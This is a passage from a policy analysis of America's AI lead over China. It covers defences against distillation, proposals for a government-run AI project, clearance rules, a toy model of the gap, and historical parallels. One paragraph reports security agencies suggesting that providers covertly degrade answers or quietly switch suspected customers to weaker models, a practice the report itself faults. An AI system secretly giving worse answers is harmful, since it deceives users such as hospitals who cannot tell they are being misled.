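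Withholding also works poorly if only some companies do it. According to The Business Times, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs harder to distil. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that American open-weight models are even easier to learn from, and that the Trump administration supports them while accusing Moonshot of copying.

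Companies can also make copying harder while still selling access to their models. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, found its defences too strong and switched to the older Opus 4.6. If that is right, good defences can force a competitor to learn from an older model. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plan to counter distillation will worry Chinese labs much.

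The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend checking customers' identities more carefully and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Providers can also limit the depth of reasoning in their answers or quietly switch suspects to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A hospital or a software company could make bad decisions based on those answers. Refusing service openly would be fairer to these customers, but real distillers would also learn that the provider had noticed them.

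Strict limits on access would affect Western companies too. A start-up in Paris or San Francisco that builds on Claude or GPT depends on getting the best model soon after it is built. If the leading labs kept their best models for themselves and a few approved partners, they would probably increase their lead over China, but also over smaller Western companies.

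## Proposals for a government-led AI project, and what they would do to the gap

The most ambitious proposals for protecting America's lead would have the government fund, guard or run the development of advanced AI. Supporters usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. By late 2026 the government hadn't started such a project, though it had become much more involved with the leading labs.

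### Three versions of the project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an official body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task.

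The Commission's proposal was closer to a very large purchasing programme than its name suggests. Congress would authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence supplies, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The recommendation doesn't mention security or foreign staff.

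The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Kyle Chan's testimony that Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals gives this objection some support. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) agrees that America needs to lead in AGI but calls the Apollo programme, which involved the whole of society, a better model than the narrowly focused Manhattan Project.

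Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much more secretive project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure site. The labs might formally stay private and work for the government much as Boeing does. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also considers it the only sane option, because he doesn't think a start-up could protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) from Chinese spies.

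Aschenbrenner's essay *Lock Down the Labs* lists what protection would require. Data centres would have no outside connections, and researchers would work in rooms built for classified information. Researchers would also need security clearances and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He thinks labs can keep their methods secret because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation.

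*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a fictional month-by-month scenario. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to steal the weights of the best model at "OpenBrain", the leading American lab. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. By May its Pentagon contract requires clearances for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain fires or sidelines some foreigners, people whose politics look suspect, and people who worry about AI safety and might become whistleblowers. One spy, who isn't a Chinese national, keeps sending secrets to Beijing until the government wiretaps the staff.

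Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, so the part set in 2026 can be checked. It put the leading Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026, which was close to the actual gap. It also had Beijing starting to merge its best researchers into one collective, but there is no public sign of that. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe everything after 2026 as much more uncertain, and in July 2025 they added a year and a half to their central forecast for AI that codes better than any human.

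### Who could work on it

A requirement for security clearances would work like a rule about nationality, though none of the three versions contains an explicit one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), on bringing experts into government during a crisis, notes that this work often needs clearances only US citizens can get, and that a significant portion of AI experts in America aren't citizens.

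A clearance rule would go further than the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, because that order exempted permanent residents. About two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in the US earned their first degree abroad, though many have since become citizens.

Even citizens would have to wait for a clearance, and the Institute for Law & AI says that a Secret clearance, one of the lower levels, typically takes several months. In *AI 2027*, the government hurries the process, so most of OpenBrain's employees get clearances within two months. Losing the others does little harm in that scenario because AI already does most of the research, but a project that started today would depend much more on the people it excluded.

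Aschenbrenner wants to include allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, so some of their citizens might be able to take part. He doesn't say what would happen to the Chinese researchers now at American labs. Most would presumably have to leave the core team, and Chinese companies would be eager to hire them.

The case for accepting these losses depends on how much China is stealing now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another call for more government involvement, claims that all the leading labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Aschenbrenner quotes a similar claim by the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls it an assumption. No public case has confirmed either claim.

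Aschenbrenner also estimates that stealing the labs' methods would be worth at least as much to China as having ten times the computing power. At the rate implied by IFP's figures, about 3.3 months per doubling, that would be worth

3.3 × log₂(10) ≈ 11 months.

By the same figures, everything that has helped Chinese labs catch up so far, including their own efficiency work, has gained them only about six months. But Aschenbrenner meant the secrets that labs would develop on the way to AGI, so his estimate could still prove right.

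### What Washington has done instead

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the official programme closest to these proposals in its language. His executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order told the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data with the supercomputers at its national laboratories so that scientists could use AI in their research. The mission may be good for science, but it isn't an attempt to build AGI and probably has little effect on the gap between American and Chinese frontier models.

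On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (An order he signed the same day tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that sign agree to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

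The accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The commitments concern what the models might do, and none deals with spies or foreign staff. A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests an interest in security but doesn't show what power the Force will have over the labs.

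The Pentagon has been much harsher towards one of the companies that signed. Early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Such a label discourages defence contractors from using a company's products, which leaves more of the military market to OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government therefore favoured some leading labs over another for reasons unrelated to the quality of their models. The designation doesn't seem to have kept Anthropic from the frontier, since its Claude Fable 5.2 was still far ahead of the best Chinese model in November.

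Safety controls cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If an outside audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% for a start-up that spends $50 million. Start-ups haven't signed the accord and don't have to follow it, but its text raises the possibility of turning the measures into law. Small companies could then end up under standards that their biggest competitors wrote. Congress could avoid this by exempting small companies.

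A full national project would hurt smaller labs much more. Under the Commission's DX rating, a start-up might have to wait for the chips it had ordered until the project had received all of its own. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The plan would strengthen the leading American lab against China by putting its American competitors out of business.

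### How much secrecy could widen the gap

A project could widen the American lead by reducing spillover or speeding up American research. It could also narrow the lead if secrecy slowed American research or Beijing responded by spending more. A simple formula, devised for this report and not fitted to data, illustrates how these effects combine.

Suppose the best American models gain *a* points a year on Epoch's index, and Chinese models would gain *b* points a year without any help from America. Spillover adds to Chinese progress, and it adds more when the gap is larger because there is more to learn. Call the gap *G* and let each point of it give Chinese labs an extra *s* points a year. Each year the gap then changes by

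a − b − sG.

A small gap grows because Chinese labs have little left to copy, and a large one shrinks. It stops changing when it reaches

G = (a − b) / s.

American models have recently gained about 15 points a year. With *b* = 9 and *s* = 0.7, the gap settles at 6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 points, or about seven months of American progress. Both *b* and *s* are assumed values that reproduce the gap Epoch observes, so the match isn't evidence that the formula is right.

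| | a | b | s | Settled gap (points) | Settled gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 9 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Spillover halved | 15 | 9 | 0.35 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| Spillover halved, American labs slower | 12 | 9 | 0.35 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| More Chinese state support | 15 | 11 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| All three changes | 12 | 11 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| American labs faster | 18 | 9 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 8.6 |

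Halving spillover doubles the settled gap, but the gap takes years to get there. Starting from 8.6 points, after *t* years it is

17.1 − 8.6e^(−0.35t),

which comes to about 11 points after one year and 14 after three. A government that imposed strict secrecy in 2027 and looked at the results in 2028 might well be disappointed.

If secrecy also slowed American labs by a fifth, to 12 points a year, the whole gain in points would disappear. The gap in months would still rise from 6.9 to 8.6, but only because American labs would take longer to make the same progress.

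Aschenbrenner considers a smaller slowdown and argues that America would be better off advancing at 90% of its current speed than having everything stolen. With *a* = 13.5 and spillover halved, the gap settles at 12.9 points, so on these numbers the slowdown is worthwhile in the long run. After one year, though, the gap would be only 9.8 points. His comparison is also too favourable to secrecy, because China clearly isn't getting everything now and no project would stop every leak.

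Halving spillover would be hard. To stop distillation, a project would probably have to keep its best models off the market, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The government might then have to replace the lost income.

Chinese state support could also offset the gains. If it raised *b* from 9 to 11, the gap would settle at 5.7 points. An American Manhattan Project would give Beijing an obvious reason to provide that support. If all three changes happened together, the lead would fall to less than three points. A well-run project might instead speed up American research by pooling chips and talent. If *a* rose to 18, the gap would settle at 12.9 points without any extra secrecy.

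The formula would no longer hold if AI sped up AI research, because *a* would keep rising as the models improved and the gap might never settle. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of progress in training methods every month by June 2027. A lead of a few months could then become enormous, but stolen weights could immediately give China the same acceleration. That possibility is Aschenbrenner's greatest fear and the best reason to protect weights strongly before anyone is sure the protection will be needed.

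### Would a bigger lead be worth having?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that racing for a lead is self-defeating. He mainly criticizes the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win. He says this makes sense only if an early lead lasts, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and being first helps security more than careless development harms it. The second condition matters less for a national project, because it could impose strict rules of its own, but the case for such a project still depends on a lead lasting.

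His evidence that leads are brief is mixed. He cites the fall in the best American model's lead on Arena, from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But percentages of Arena ratings mean very little, and by March 2026 the lead had risen to 2.7%. He also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, though that may only mean the best models were all near the maximum score.

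Epoch's seven-month average supports part of his argument, since it means an American company can't expect to have a new capability to itself for long. But American models have held an overall lead since 2023 because they keep improving too.

Abiri and Aschenbrenner mostly disagree about whether such a lead is useful. Abiri thinks a country that races takes on permanent risks for a temporary advantage, since its rivals get the same dangerous abilities months later. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of one or two years so that American labs have time to stop and fix safety problems, and he agrees that a lead of one or two months would be dangerous. With the formula's starting values for *a* and *b*, a two-year lead is 30 points and requires *s* to fall to 0.2, a cut of more than 70%. A lead also only helps with safety if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and a government that had just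 spent trillions of dollars to win a race might not be.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that if one country seems about to get superintelligence first, its rivals may sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the worst case, by bombing its data centres. The paper compares the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence. A single secure site like the one Aschenbrenner proposes would be easier to protect from spies than a dozen company offices, but it would also be an obvious target for sabotage.

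### Los Alamos and Klaus Fuchs

The original Manhattan Project depended on foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi, who led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, didn't become an American citizen until 1944. Hans Bethe, who had left Germany after the Nazis came to power, headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory.

The project also had some of the tightest security in American history, but Soviet intelligence got through it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain and become a British subject, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

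A ban on foreign-born scientists would have kept out Fuchs, but also Fermi and Bethe, and it wouldn't have stopped Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, two Americans who passed secrets from the same laboratory. Without the refugees, the United States probably wouldn't have built the bomb in time to use it in the war, so hiring them was worth the damage Fuchs did.

Secrecy did have one apparent success. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Aschenbrenner calls this mistake decisive. Historians are less sure, because the German project also had far less money and official support than the American one. Keeping the result secret helped because the Germans' own measurement was wrong.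 A Chinese lab that runs its own experiments may well find what an American lab is hiding.

The comparison with AI also has two weaknesses, one that favors excluding Chinese researchers and one that favors keeping them. Many of the refugees at Los Alamos had a personal reason to want Germany defeated, while Chinese researchers mostly came to America to study and work, and many have relatives in China whom the authorities there could pressure. But a Chinese researcher who lost a job at Anthropic or Google today could be working at DeepSeek or Moonshot within months, whereas a refugee physicist whom Los Alamos turned away in 1943 wasn't going to join the German bomb project.

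### The race to forecast the weather by computer

*The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how countries competed after the Second World War to forecast the weather by solving physical equations on the first electronic computers. Several countries were trying to catch up with the leader, which makes the race useful for thinking about how a leader loses ground. The Americans started well ahead. In 1950, a group that included the mathematician John von Neumann published the first successful computer forecasts after running the ENIAC, an early US Army computer, for 33 days and nights.

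Sweden wanted to buy American computers, but in 1948 the State Department indicated that it would tightly restrict their export, so a Swedish government board built its own, drawing heavily on von Neumann's design. Its second machine, BESK, was ready by December 1953 and was briefly the fastest in the world. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, one of the leading meteorologists in America, also returned to Sweden after the government created a professorship for him in Stockholm. He invited many of his former American colleagues to visit. In September 1954 his group produced real-time forecasts for a military exercise with 45,000 troops, a year before the United States had a regular service.

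In the formula's terms, the American restrictions raised Sweden's own pace but did little to reduce spillover, since the research was public and the researchers moved freely. Beijing's push for Huawei chips is a similar response. But a Swedish government board could build one of the world's best computers in the 1950s, while Chinese chipmakers can't yet match the most advanced factories abroad.

Other countries had different problems. Japan's researchers were quick to build on the 1950 results, but they had little money and no suitable computer until 1959, and nearly a dozen of their graduate students left for American universities. A government that takes charge of a technology can also delay it, as happened in Britain. The country had both expertise and experience with computers, and its weather service got its own machine in 1959. But the service didn't issue regular computer forecasts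 until 1965, partly because the head of the research programme wasn't keen on replacing human forecasters.

Sweden's computer industry didn't survive for long after the US relaxed its export controls in the 1960s, because IBM entered the market and Swedish manufacturers couldn't compete. Selling computers to Sweden did more for American dominance there than withholding them had. This would be harder to repeat with China, which has a much larger market and, if Trump's account is right, has already turned down Nvidia chips to protect its own manufacturers.
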